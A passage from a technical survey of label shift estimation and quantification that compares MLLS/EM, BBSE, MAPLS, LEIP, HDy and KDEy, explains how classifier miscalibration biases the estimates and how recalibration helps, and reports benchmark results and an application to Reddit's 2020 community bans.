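Choosing the strength of the prior, λ, is harder. Ye and colleagues first calculate the maximum likelihood estimate and then set λ with a formula. The formula strengthens the prior if the source is imbalanced, the estimated shift is large or the first estimate is already close to equal frequencies, but it does not include the number of target cases. An ordinary prior matters less as data accumulate, but this one keeps pulling the estimate towards equal frequencies even with unlimited data and a perfect classifier.

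MAPLS estimated the weights more accurately than MLLS, BBSE and RLLS in 50% to 55% of the settings on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and in 68% to 92% of the settings on ImageNet and Places, a dataset of scenes. It helped most when the source was imbalanced and the target nearly balanced. For a model trained on an imbalanced version of ImageNet, when the most common target class was twice as common as the rarest, MAPLS reduced the mean squared error in the weights from 24.4 to 2.6. When the most common class was 50 times as common, it reduced the error from 36.1 to 20.3. Part of the gain in the first case is expected because the prior favours balanced targets.

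Ye and colleagues also draw thousands of plausible sets of class frequencies from the posterior distribution instead of calculating only the best one. The spread of these samples shows how uncertain each class's frequency is, but it does not account for errors in the classifier's probabilities.

### Recent variants

In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) let α differ between classes and re-estimate it in every round. To save computation, they set each α in proportion to the latest estimate of that class's share. The prior therefore moves with the estimate, and serves more to limit the size of each step than to express outside knowledge about the frequencies. In one CIFAR-100 test, they trained the classifier on imbalanced data and applied it to a target in which some classes were about 50 times as common as others. The error,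 measured by the *KL divergence* (zero when the estimated frequencies are exactly right), was 0.190 for MLLS, 0.103 for MAPLS and 0.079 for their method. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method related to BBSE, which uses the confusion matrix.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the repeated averaging with a method called LEIP. It first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, adjusts each one's probabilities to the class frequencies counted so far, and adds its most probable label to the count. Finally, it uses the resulting frequencies to adjust the probabilities of all the cases and counts the labels again.

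LEIP estimated the weights more accurately than EM on CIFAR-10 with random target frequencies, after the classifier was recalibrated with a separate bias correction for each class. With 2,500 validation images, LEIP's mean squared error was 0.0006 for moderate shifts and 0.0021 for severe shifts, compared with 0.0012 and 0.0032 for EM. On MNIST, LEIP also did better than EM after the same kind of recalibration, but usually did slightly worse without recalibration.

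LEIP relies on the confident predictions being almost always right. In the worked example, it would count the 30 cases with a score of 0.9 as positive and the other 70 as negative, and none of the adjustments would change a label. It would therefore estimate 30% instead of 25%, and a larger target sample with the same mix of scores would not bring the estimate closer.

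## How much does miscalibration distort the estimates?

Maximum likelihood treats a classifier's scores as true probabilities. If a model assigns 95% confidence to predictions that are right only 84% of the time, some of that error carries over into the estimated class frequencies. A larger target sample does not remove the error, because the scores for the new cases are miscalibrated in the same way.

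### A two-class example

Suppose half of the source cases are positive and a classifier is right with probability a in both classes. It always has the same confidence s, so its score for the positive class is s when it predicts "positive" and 1 − s when it predicts "negative". It is calibrated if s = a. When the true target prevalence is q, the share of target cases with a positive prediction is

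r = a q + (1 − a)(1 − q)

MLLS uses only the scores, which imply an accuracy of s. It therefore settles on the prevalence q̂ at which a classifier with accuracy s would produce the observed share:

r = s q̂ + (1 − s)(1 − q̂)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and solving for the error gives

q̂ − q = (a − s)(2q − 1)/(2s − 1)

With accuracy a = 0.84, stated confidence s = 0.95 and true prevalence q = 0.8, the classifier labels 70.4% of the target cases positive, and MLLS estimates a prevalence of 0.727. With 1,000 target cases, the standard error is only 1.6 percentage points, so most of the 7.3-point error is bias. Hard BBSE would be right on average, because it uses the measured accuracy of 84% instead of the stated confidence.

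The table gives the MLLS estimate for the same classifier at other levels of confidence, with unlimited target data.

| Stated confidence | True prevalence 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 64.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 84% (calibrated) | 60.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 75.5% | 88.3% |
| 95% | 57.6% | 72.7% | 84.0% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 70.4% | 80.6% |

The error grows with both the overconfidence and the size of the shift, and it is zero if the target is as balanced as the source. At 100% confidence, MLLS makes no correction for the classifier's errors and just counts the predicted labels, which gives the largest error that overconfidence can cause in this example.

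Underconfidence can distort the estimate more than overconfidence. When the true prevalence is 80%, a confidence 10 points too high lowers the estimate by 6.8 points, but one 10 points too low raises it by 12.5 points. When the classifier is underconfident, MLLS corrects for more mistakes than the classifier makes, and the divisor 2s − 1 shrinks as the confidence s approaches one half, which makes the error larger.

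Garg and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for inputs from two bell curves, with a classifier that splits them at the midpoint. If the curves are centred at 1 and −1, that classifier is right 84% of the time. (Their statement of the example swaps the classifier's two probabilities, but the proof has them in the right order.)

### A bound for any number of classes

The general result of Garg and colleagues has the same ingredients. With m target cases, the error in the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most

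‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ) × [ (a term that shrinks like 1/√m) + C × E ]

E is the canonical calibration error, which is the root-mean-square distance between each vector of scores and the actual class frequencies among the source cases that receive that vector. In the two-class example, E is √2 × 0.11, or about 0.16. C is a constant, and σ measures how well the scores separate the classes. σ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how sharply the likelihood peaks. A classifier with similar scores for two classes has a small σ, which magnifies both kinds of error.

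Recalibrating the scores on n labelled source cases reduces E, but rarely to zero. The remaining error is at most the smallest error that the chosen recalibration method could achieve, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. More target cases and more validation cases therefore reduce two of the three sources of error. Only a more flexible recalibration method can reduce the third, which is the mismatch between the method and the model's actual miscalibration.

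The constants are unknown, so the bound cannot serve as a margin of error. The bound also covers the worst case, so a miscalibrated classifier may still give the right estimate, as the two-class one does when the target is balanced.

### Why calibrating each class separately is not enough

A classifier can be calibrated for every class and still cause MLLS to give wrong estimates. Garg and colleagues construct a case with three equally common classes and six equally common inputs. Each input gets scores of 10%, 20% and 70%, in a different order. Two of the inputs have a score of 10% for class A. Class A actually makes up 20% of the cases with one of these inputs and none of the cases with the other, so the score is right on average. The same is true of every other score, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated for each class.

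Suppose that A rises to 80% of the target, while B and C fall to 10% each. Of the two inputs with a score of 10% for A, the one that A sometimes produces now accounts for 12% of all cases and the other for 5%. Their errors no longer cancel, because the two inputs are no longer equally common. Even with unlimited data, MLLS estimates 83.5% for A, 8.0% for B and 8.4% for C.

Canonical calibration rules out this problem but is much harder to verify. With many classes, almost every case has a different vector of scores, so there is no group of cases with identical scores in which to count the true classes.

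### The confusion matrix as a calibration method

BBSE is roughly equivalent to MLLS with each case's scores replaced by the class frequencies among source cases with the same prediction (see the previous section). The new scores are canonically calibrated by construction, and would be however the cases were grouped. In the two-class example, the stated score of 95% would become the measured frequency of 84%.

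To test whether the resulting loss of detail explains BBSE's larger errors, Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on probabilities taken from the confusion matrix. On synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method's errors were about the same as BBSE's. Maximum likelihood on individually recalibrated scores had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than both, depending on the size of the shift. So the advantage comes from the finer probabilities, not from maximum likelihood itself.

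They also gave MLLS the true probabilities of synthetic cases, averaged within bins. As the number of bins increased, σ rose and the error fell. With four or more bins, σ was higher than with the confusion matrix.

The number of labelled source cases limits how narrow the bins can be, because the class frequencies in each bin are measured from the cases that fall in it, and narrower bins contain fewer. Most recalibration methods for neural networks therefore use no bins and adjust all the scores with a few parameters.

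*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that anyone with a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on shifted data could use it to find the class frequencies, and vice versa. The first direction holds because if scores are calibrated for the target, their average over the target data gives its class frequencies. MLLS has a weaker requirement, since its scores need to be calibrated only on the source, where labels exist.

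### Four ways to recalibrate

A neural network first computes a number for each class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. The methods below change the logits and leave the rest of the network alone. For k classes, with zᵢ as the logit of class i, they are:

| Method | New logit for class i | Parameters to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zᵢ/T | 1 |
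| No-bias vector scaling (NBVS) | cᵢzᵢ | k |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) | zᵢ/T + bᵢ | k + 1 |
| Vector scaling | cᵢzᵢ + bᵢ | 2k |

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Each bias bᵢ raises or lowers the score for class i by the same amount in every case. Practitioners usually fit the parameters by minimising the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −log(probability given to the true class), on held-out source data. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, an older method.

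*probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, notes that vector scaling can correct miscalibration that differs between classes, while a single temperature cannot. The previous section's classifier gives 60% of source cases a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, although only half of all source cases are positive. If 80% of the first group and 5% of the second are positive, the correct scores are 0.80 and 0.05. Temperature scaling can only change the two scores to t and 1 − t. The best fit, t = 0.86, gives an average score of 0.57, which is still above the true rate of 0.5. BCTS can produce both correct scores with a temperature of almost 1, so nearly all of the correction comes from its biases.

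If the positive share then falls to 20% in the target, the true weight of the positive class is 0.4. With unlimited data and the average score as the source prior, MLLS overestimates this weight by 32% on the raw scores and by 16% after temperature scaling. After BCTS, its estimate is correct.

The bias terms in BCTS and vector scaling also make the average score for each class equal that class's share of the validation data. This is because the derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to bᵢ is the average score for class i minus the share of class i in the validation data, and this derivative is zero at the minimum. Counted labels and average scores therefore give the same source prior.

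### Tests on photographs and retinal images

In 2020, Alexandari and colleagues compared EM, BBSE and RLLS after each kind of recalibration. They simulated *Dirichlet shift*, which draws the target priors at random, with a parameter α controlling how uneven they are. In a ten-class example from Zhang and colleagues, α = 0.1 gave one class 44% of the cases and six classes less than 1% each. With α = 10, every class had between 6% and 13%.

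For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks and ran ten trials with each. The table shows the median squared error in the weights for α = 0.1, with 8,000 validation images and 8,000 target images. It uses the soft versions of BBSE and RLLS.

| Recalibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| NBVS | 0.00075 | 0.00098 | 0.00094 |
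| BCTS | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |
| Vector scaling | 0.00020 | 0.00103 | 0.00091 |

Without recalibration, EM was much less accurate than BBSE and RLLS. Recalibrating with BCTS reduced EM's squared error by a factor of 36, to about a quarter of BBSE's best result. EM's typical error in a class's share fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.15. BBSE and RLLS barely changed, as expected, because they measure the classifier's errors directly.

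Under the mild shift of α = 10, calibration made little difference. EM's error was 0.00060 without calibration and 0.00047 with BCTS, which matched BBSE's error without calibration. This agrees with the two-class formula, in which the error is proportional to the shift. Under an extreme shift, with a single class making up 90% of the target, temperature scaling slightly increased EM's error, from 0.038 to 0.042, while BCTS reduced it to 0.0007.

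*Expected calibration error* (ECE), the standard measure of calibration, would not have predicted these results. It groups cases by the confidence of the predicted class and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 2.7 to 1.0 points, nearly as low as BCTS did, but removed only 13% of EM's squared error. On retinal images, NBVS had a slightly lower ECE than BCTS (2.0 against 2.2 points with 500 validation images), but when 90% of the target patients were healthy, EM's error was four times as large after NBVS as after BCTS. Ranking the methods by negative log-likelihood gave the correct order in both cases. Alexandari and colleagues found it the better guide overall, so a team choosing a recalibration method for MLLS should compare log-likelihoods on held-out source data.

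CIFAR-100 was less favourable to EM. With severe shift and 10,000 validation images, EM after BCTS had about half of RLLS's error (0.116 against 0.236). Under mild shift, the result depended on the amount of data:

| Images in each sample | EM after BCTS | RLLS after BCTS |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.092 | 0.109 |
| 8,500 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 0.073 |

RLLS kept improving with more data, but EM did not. One likely reason is that BCTS cannot fully calibrate a model with 100 classes, and more data cannot remove the error that the remaining miscalibration causes in EM.

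The retinal images came from a public competition and are graded on five levels, from healthy to severe retinopathy. In the source data, 73% were healthy. When the healthy share rose to 90%, BCTS with 500 validation images cut EM's error from 0.090 to 0.023. When that share fell to 50%, BCTS did not help, with a median error of 0.40 compared with 0.35 without it. EM still did much better than RLLS, whose error was at least 0.77 regardless of the recalibration method.

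The small validation set may explain the failure. Only about 135 of the 500 images show any disease, and BCTS has to estimate the biases of four grades from them. Errors in those grades also matter more when disease becomes more common. With 1,000 validation images, BCTS did reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.25.

### Relaxing the calibration requirement

LEIP, the incremental method of Zhang and colleagues, starts by counting only the most confident predictions. The share it counts at this stage equals the model's sensitivity for the class it recognises worst. If that sensitivity is 85%, LEIP counts the most confident 85% of cases.

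Zhang and colleagues argue that, because LEIP counts labels instead of averaging scores, it does not need canonical calibration. It only needs the highest-scoring class after adjustment to the new priors to match the class that would be highest with the true probabilities. They acknowledge that meeting this condition for every possible set of priors would require canonical calibration.

However, LEIP can still get the total wrong, as in the previous section's example. The classifier in the two-class example meets the weaker requirement, since "negative" remains the more probable class for its negative predictions even at a prevalence of 80%. Miscalibration doesn't change LEIP's estimate, which would be 70.4% whether the classifier's stated confidence was 84% or 95%, but that is further from 80% than EM's 72.7%.

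Recalibration still made a large difference in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The table shows mean squared errors for α = 0.1 and 2,500 validation images, averaged over 50 random shifts.

| Recalibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0053 | 0.0141 | 0.0126 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0076 |
| BCTS | 0.0047 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0041 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |

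LEIP beat EM in every row, but RLLS beat both without recalibration or with temperature scaling alone. These results support the main finding of the 2020 study by Alexandari and colleagues under a stricter design. Zhang and colleagues used each image at most once, whereas Alexandari and colleagues drew target images with replacement, so the same image could appear repeatedly in a heavily shifted sample.

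The case for bias correction weakens when the weights are computed differently. The table divides the estimated target frequencies by the model's average scores, as the 2020 study did. When Zhang and colleagues divided by counted label frequencies instead, EM's error after temperature scaling fell from 0.0095 to 0.0025, below its error after BCTS. On MNIST with 500 validation images, EM with the same division had an error of 0.0006 without recalibration, compared with 0.0014 after BCTS. The way class frequencies are turned into weights can matter as much as the recalibration, at least for accurate models trained on balanced classes.

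### Tests with language models

Language models can also act as classifiers, and some products now return a probability for each option the user supplies. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested three such models on five text datasets. The models had no training data for these tasks, so they had no source prior. The paper instead used each model's average prediction on a development set, which requires no labels.

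A simulation with three classes distorted perfectly calibrated scores and measured the share of probability that EM then assigned to the wrong classes. This error was 1.5 points for the original scores, 1.6 for overconfident ones and 2.5 for underconfident ones. Assuming no shift would have given an error of 28.3 points, so correcting with moderately miscalibrated scores was still far better than not correcting at all. The greater harm from underconfidence fits the two-class formula, but the underconfident scores were also further from calibrated, with an ECE of 6.3 points against 2.4 for the overconfident ones.

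Strong underconfidence occurs in practice. When Iqbal and colleagues trained a conventional text classifier on 2,500 examples from 150 classes, its accuracy was 82% but its average confidence was only 32%. They suspect that training stopped too early.

The experiments on real data measured the ECE of the adjusted probabilities under simulated shift, not the error in the weights. On the hardest dataset, social media posts that people had labelled for hate speech, the ECE for Jev, a commercial model, was 27.1 points without correction, 25.4 after EM alone and 7.1 after BCTS followed by EM. Across the two datasets on which most models were poorly calibrated, BCTS followed by EM gave the lowest ECE for 13 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the gain came from the recalibration, which needs labels, rather than from the new priors.

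Using the true class frequencies as the source prior raised Jev's ECE to 35.2 points. The three commercial and open models assigned hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up 31% of the posts. With the true 31% as the source prior, EM treats this bias as a label shift, as in the previous section's example. When a model is strongly biased and there are no labels to recalibrate it, its own average prediction is therefore the safer source prior, even though it estimates the true class frequencies poorly.

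## What has research on counting classes found about which estimators work best?

The confusion-matrix correction and maximum likelihood are also used, under other names, in *quantification*, a branch of machine learning that aims to estimate class frequencies rather than label individual cases. Much of it goes back to two papers by George Forman, *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005) and *Quantifying Counts and Costs via Classification* (2008). Moreo, González and del Coz (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification*, give the mix of plankton species in a water sample as a typical problem. A marine biologist wants to know the proportions and doesn't need the species of each cell.

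The obvious method, called *classify and count*, is to classify every case and count the labels. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time in each of two classes. If half the cases are positive, it labels 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 50% positive, which is correct. If the true share falls to 2%, it labels 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.8% positive, more than three times the true share, although it is still right 95% of the time.

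Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* that a classifier can reach high accuracy by producing fewer false positives but more false negatives. Its counts are then wrong even in the population it was built for.

### Familiar methods under other names

| Name in quantification | Abbreviation | Name in the earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | CC | Counting predicted labels |
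| Probabilistic classify and count | PCC | Averaging the scores |
| Adjusted classify and count | ACC or AC | Rogan–Gladen formula, hard BBSE |
| Probabilistic adjusted classify and count | PACC or PAC | Soft BBSE |
| Expectation maximization quantifier | EMQ or SLD | MLLS, computed with EM |

SLD stands for Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker.

Forman also changed the threshold above which a score counts as positive. The two-class correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and when positives are rare in the source, the usual threshold of 0.5 can make this divisor tiny. For example, a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 99.5% give a divisor of 0.095. A lower threshold might give a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which makes the classifier less accurate overall but raises the divisor to 0.70. Forman's *TSMax* method picks the threshold with the largest divisor. His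 *median sweep* calculates an estimate at every threshold, drops those with a small divisor (Forman recommended a minimum of 0.25) and takes the median of the rest.

### Matching the whole distribution of scores

Forman's *mixture model* uses the full distribution of classifier scores, whereas hard predictions record only which side of a threshold each score falls on. Under label shift, the target score distribution is a mixture of the source score distributions for positives and negatives. The estimated prevalence is the proportion of positives that makes this mixture best fit the target scores.

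*HDy*, which González-Castro and colleagues published in 2013, does this with histograms. Suppose the scores fall into four bins as follows:

| Score | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source positives | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Source negatives | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Target | 45% | 17% | 13% | 25% |

HDy tries different proportions of positives and measures how far each mixture is from the target histogram. Its measure is the *Hellinger distance*, which for histograms with shares aᵢ and bᵢ is

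√(1 − Σᵢ √(aᵢ bᵢ))

A mixture with 50% positives would put 35%, 15%, 15% and 35% in the four bins, at a distance of 0.089 from the target. The distance is 0.047 with 20% positives and zero with 30%, so the estimate is 30%. In real samples, random variation keeps the smallest distance above zero.

With only two bins, HDy gives the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen formula whenever that answer lies between 0% and 100%. More bins preserve more of the information in the scores but leave fewer cases in each. The inventors of HDy ran it with 10 to 110 bins, in steps of 10, and took the median estimate. Maletzke and colleagues later argued that the best number is usually below 20. HDy does not need calibrated scores, because it compares a classifier's scores on unlabelled cases with the same classifier's scores on labelled ones.

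Histograms are harder to use with many classes. Ten bins for each of three scores make a grid of 1,000 cells, most of them nearly empty, so earlier researchers used a separate histogram for each score. As Moreo and colleagues argue, this discards any relationship between the scores. Suppose that members of class A receive the score vectors (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) equally often, while members of class B receive (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) equally often. Each vector occurs in only one class, but each score is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 equally often in both classes, so separate histograms would be identical for A and B.

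Another workaround is to estimate the share of each class against all the others combined, then rescale the estimates to add up to one. But the mix of classes within any merged class may change, and the label shift assumption then fails for the two-class problem even if it holds for the original one.

The solution that Moreo and colleagues propose, *KDEy*, replaces histograms with *kernel density estimation*. It places a small bell-shaped bump on the score vector of every labelled source case, and the average of the bumps for class y is a smooth density f_y. KDEy can then choose the class frequencies q(y) that maximise

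Σᵢ log Σᵧ q(y) f_y(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score vector of target case i. This is the MLLS objective with one substitution. MLLS uses p(y | x)/p(y), taken from the classifier's own probabilities, and so depends on their calibration. KDEy measures from labelled cases how common each kind of score vector is in each class. In exchange, it needs enough labelled cases to estimate those densities, and someone has to choose the width of the bumps.

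Bell-shaped bumps fit probabilities badly near zero. A bump centred on (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) spreads partly over vectors with negative entries, which no classifier can produce. Neural networks make many predictions like this one. Ordinary distance also treats a change from 0.01 to 0.02 like one from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first doubles the probability. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, instead compare the logarithms of ratios between scores. Logarithms become unstable close to zero, so the method first moves every vector towards equal probabilities by an adjustable amount.

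Without that adjustment, the method failed badly on five benchmarks. Tuning the adjusted method on validation data led to almost no pull on 31% of the 42 datasets and a pull of 99.9% on 17%. At 99.9%, the method behaves much like the original KDEy.

### How researchers test the methods

Researchers rarely have hundreds of real populations with known class frequencies, so they make artificial ones. Under the *artificial prevalence protocol*, they choose a set of class frequencies, draw cases from a labelled dataset to match it, hide the labels and compare each method's estimate with the chosen frequencies. They repeat this for many sets of frequencies, often selected so that every possible combination is equally likely. Because they sample at random within each class, label shift holds by construction.

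The way the test samples' class frequencies are chosen affects what the average error measures. With two classes and uniformly drawn frequencies, only one sample in twenty has a prevalence below 5%, so a method could estimate rare diseases poorly and still have a low average error. With 28 classes and frequencies drawn the same way, about 24% of the class shares are below 1%.

*Absolute error* is the difference between the estimated and true share of a class, usually averaged over classes. *Relative error* divides that difference by the true share. If a method estimates 2% for a class that makes up 1% of the sample and 51% for one that makes up 50%, both absolute errors are one percentage point, but the relative errors are 100% and 2%. Relative error therefore penalizes errors on rare classes more heavily. It also carries over to importance weights, because doubling a class's estimated share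 doubles its weight. Relative error becomes infinite for a class that is absent from the sample, so researchers add a small constant to the shares before dividing.

### The large comparisons

Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, tested 24 methods on 40 datasets. The two-class experiments combined six source prevalences from 5% to 90%, twelve target prevalences from 0% to 90%, and four ways of dividing the data between source and target. With ten random draws of each combination, they made almost 2.8 million runs. Every method that needed a classifier used the same logistic regression. The table gives the average error in the estimated prevalence for some of the methods.

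| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Median sweep | 4.4 |
| Forman's mixture model | 4.5 |
| TSMax | 4.9 |
| HDy | 5.4 |
| Soft BBSE (PAC) | 5.4 |
| MLLS (EM) | 6.7 |
| Hard BBSE (AC) | 16.2 |
| Averaging the scores | 24.1 |
| Counting predicted labels | 26.5 |

TSMax and hard BBSE performed very differently, even though they use the same formula and differ only in the threshold. Several of the source samples were highly imbalanced, and on such samples the usual threshold gives a small divisor.

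Which methods rank highest depends on the error measure. Forman's mixture model and median sweep had the best average ranks on absolute error. HDy ranked best on a measure based on the KL divergence, which penalises methods that estimate a small class's share as close to zero. The differences between these three methods were not statistically significant on either measure.

EM's error varied widely between datasets. It had the lowest error of all 24 methods on several of the hardest datasets, such as a survey of students' opinions of their courses (8 points, against 12 for median sweep). But on a collection of spam and ordinary emails, its error was 13 points, against 2 for median sweep. Schumacher and colleagues did not recalibrate the logistic regression's probabilities, so miscalibration is a likely cause of the bad results.

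Some of the methods in the study train a classifier specifically to get the counts right. The rationale is that estimating a few proportions is easier than labelling every case correctly. These methods were among the worst, apparently because most of them still count predicted labels and so remain biased when the class frequencies change.

In Schumacher and colleagues' tests with three to five classes, the best methods, including EM and soft BBSE, handled all classes at once. Even median sweep and HDy were not competitive when applied to one class at a time. Errors were also larger than with two classes.

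In a 2026 study covering up to 100 classes, Moreo and colleagues drew 500 samples from each of 42 datasets of texts, images and tables, with every combination of class frequencies equally likely. They then ranked six methods on each dataset (1 is best).

| Method | Average rank for class shares | Average rank for weights |
|---|---|---|
| KDEy with log-ratios | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Original KDEy | 2.2 | 2.3 |
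| MLLS | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| BBSE | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Counting predicted labels | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Averaging the scores | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The log-ratio version of KDEy estimated class shares significantly better than MLLS, but not significantly better than the original KDEy. Conditions favored MLLS more than in the study by Schumacher and colleagues, because the researchers recalibrated the image classifiers with BCTS and tuned every classifier for counting. When they drew class frequencies that were close to equal, most methods, including plain counting, gave similar results. The other methods outperformed plain counting when a few classes made up most of the target.

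The field also has competitions, LeQua 2022 and LeQua 2024. The organisers supply fixed target samples without labels for individual cases, so everyone works on the same samples, but other researchers can't redraw them with different class frequencies.

Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) tested twelve methods on three two-class tasks from these competitions in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*. Each task has 6,000 samples of 250 cases, with prevalences from 0% to 100%. Positives make up about 80% of the source data. EM had the lowest absolute error after recalibration with vector scaling, but KDEy was clearly best on a set of reviews in which 98% of the classifier's training examples were positive.

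Across these comparisons, uncorrected counts and averages do badly whenever the shift is large, and methods that use the full scores generally beat hard BBSE at its usual threshold. The ranking of the better methods varies much more from one comparison to the next. A team choosing between them could draw artificial samples from its own labelled data, using the class frequencies it expects, and check which method has the smallest error.

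### Intervals for the estimates

A single best estimate doesn't show how far off it may be. Researchers usually address this with the *bootstrap*. They redraw the source and target samples many times with replacement, repeat the estimate each time and report the range that contains, say, 90% of the results. Igiraneza and colleagues propose *Precise Quantifier* (PQ), a Bayesian alternative for two classes. Like HDy, PQ sorts scores into bins, but it treats both the prevalence and the share of each class that falls in each bin as unknown, so its interval reflects the limited size of both samples.

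PQ works best with *quantile bins*, whose edges are set so that each bin holds the same number of source cases. The researchers showed why with a simulation in which they drew scores from two overlapping bell curves, then distorted them by adding a constant to every score's log-odds in both source and target. This keeps the cases in the same order, but the largest constant, 5, moves a score of 0.5 to 0.993.

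With eight bins of equal width, the top bin starts at 0.875. After the largest distortion, it would contain every case whose original score was above about 0.045, which is roughly 90% of the negatives and nearly all of the positives, so the histograms of the two classes look almost the same. As the distortion grew, HDy and the equal-width version of PQ became less accurate, and their intervals contained the true prevalence less often even though they were wider. KDEy also lost accuracy and coverage, but PQ with quantile bins was unaffected.

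EM also remained accurate, but the test was easy for it because the miscalibration was a constant added to the log-odds, which the bias term in vector scaling can remove completely. Miscalibration that varies from case to case would be harder to correct.

In the simulations without distortion, PQ gave the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage when the classifier separated the classes well and the labelled sample was more than half the size of the target sample. EM with the bootstrap came second. Their point estimates had similar errors in the simulations, but EM's were more accurate on the reviews and the LeQua tasks.

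In the simulations, every method was more precise when the classes were better separated. Igiraneza and colleagues contrast this with Schumacher and colleagues' finding that tuning the classifier rarely helped much. The two results are compatible, because tuning may change a classifier only slightly, whereas the simulations ranged from heavily overlapping classes to almost distinct ones.

PQ's interval is for the share of positives in the target sample, not in the population it was drawn from. If 300 of 1,000 sampled patients are ill, a perfect classifier would give the sample's prevalence exactly, but the estimate for the population would still have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. PQ's interval therefore suits a hospital planning treatment for last week's patients but is too narrow for an epidemiologist studying the region.

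For more than two classes, Moreo and colleagues (2026) turn KDEy into a Bayesian method by combining its likelihood with a prior on the class shares. They checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true shares of all the classes at once. The table gives the average gap between that rate and 95%, in percentage points, before and after an adjustment that widens or narrows the intervals.

| Method | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
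|---|---|---|
| Bayesian BBSE (Ziegler and Czyż) | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Bayesian MLLS (MAPLS) | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Bayesian KDEy, original | 20.3 | 12.9 |
| Bayesian KDEy with log-ratios | 21.7 | 12.9 |
| Bootstrapped counting | 60.5 | not adjusted |

Coverage can exceed 95% by at most five points, so average gaps this large mean the intervals were often too narrow. Bayesian BBSE probably had the best coverage at first because it allows for errors in the measured confusion matrix, whereas Bayesian KDEy treats its estimated densities as exact. Bayesian BBSE also had wider intervals and less accurate point estimates.

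The adjustment raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, so a T above 1 widens the intervals. The researchers chose T using artificial samples drawn from held-out labelled data. These samples also obey label shift, so a good result after the adjustment doesn't show that the intervals will be reliable if the inputs within each class change.

### An application to content moderation

On 29 June 2020, the discussion site Reddit closed many of its communities in what became known as the Great Ban. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) studied 16,828 users who had been active in 15 of them. A platform considering a ban might want to know how many users will become more toxic or leave, even if it cannot predict which ones.

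The researchers described each user by 753 features of their behaviour before the ban, such as writing style and the tone of their comments. They compared the seven months before the ban with the seven months after it, and sorted users into five levels of change, from "highly decreased" to "highly increased". They did this separately for activity, toxicity and the variety of communities each user took part in.

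Because the levels are ordered, the error measure gives more weight to mistakes that are more levels off. On a scale from 0 to 1, placing 10% of users one level too high gives an error of 0.025, while placing them four levels too high gives 0.1. The researchers trained logistic regressions on 500 to 8,000 users and tested each on 1,000 artificial samples of 500 other users, with random shares of the five levels.

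Counting predicted labels gave poor estimates for all three kinds of behaviour, and more training data hardly helped. Soft BBSE was much better and EM was best, with errors that kept falling as the training set grew. Tessa and colleagues left out KDEy because it would have taken too long to run on their many combinations of features. All of the users had lived through the same ban, so the experiment does not test whether the estimates would hold for the next one. Users who become more toxic then may have a different history from those who did in 2020.

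## How should predictions and decision thresholds change once the new frequencies are known?

When a disease becomes more common, a patient with a given X-ray is more likely to have it, even though the classifier's score stays the same. Under label shift, a short calculation adjusts each score for the new class frequencies without retraining the classifier.

### Correcting a single prediction

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an input x is proportional to p(x | y) p(y) in the source. In the target it is proportional to p(x | y) q(y), because label shift leaves p(x | y) unchanged. The two differ only by the factor w(y) = q(y)/p(y), so

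q(y | x) = w(y) p(y | x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j | x)

The EM algorithm makes the same adjustment in every round, using its current guess for q(y).

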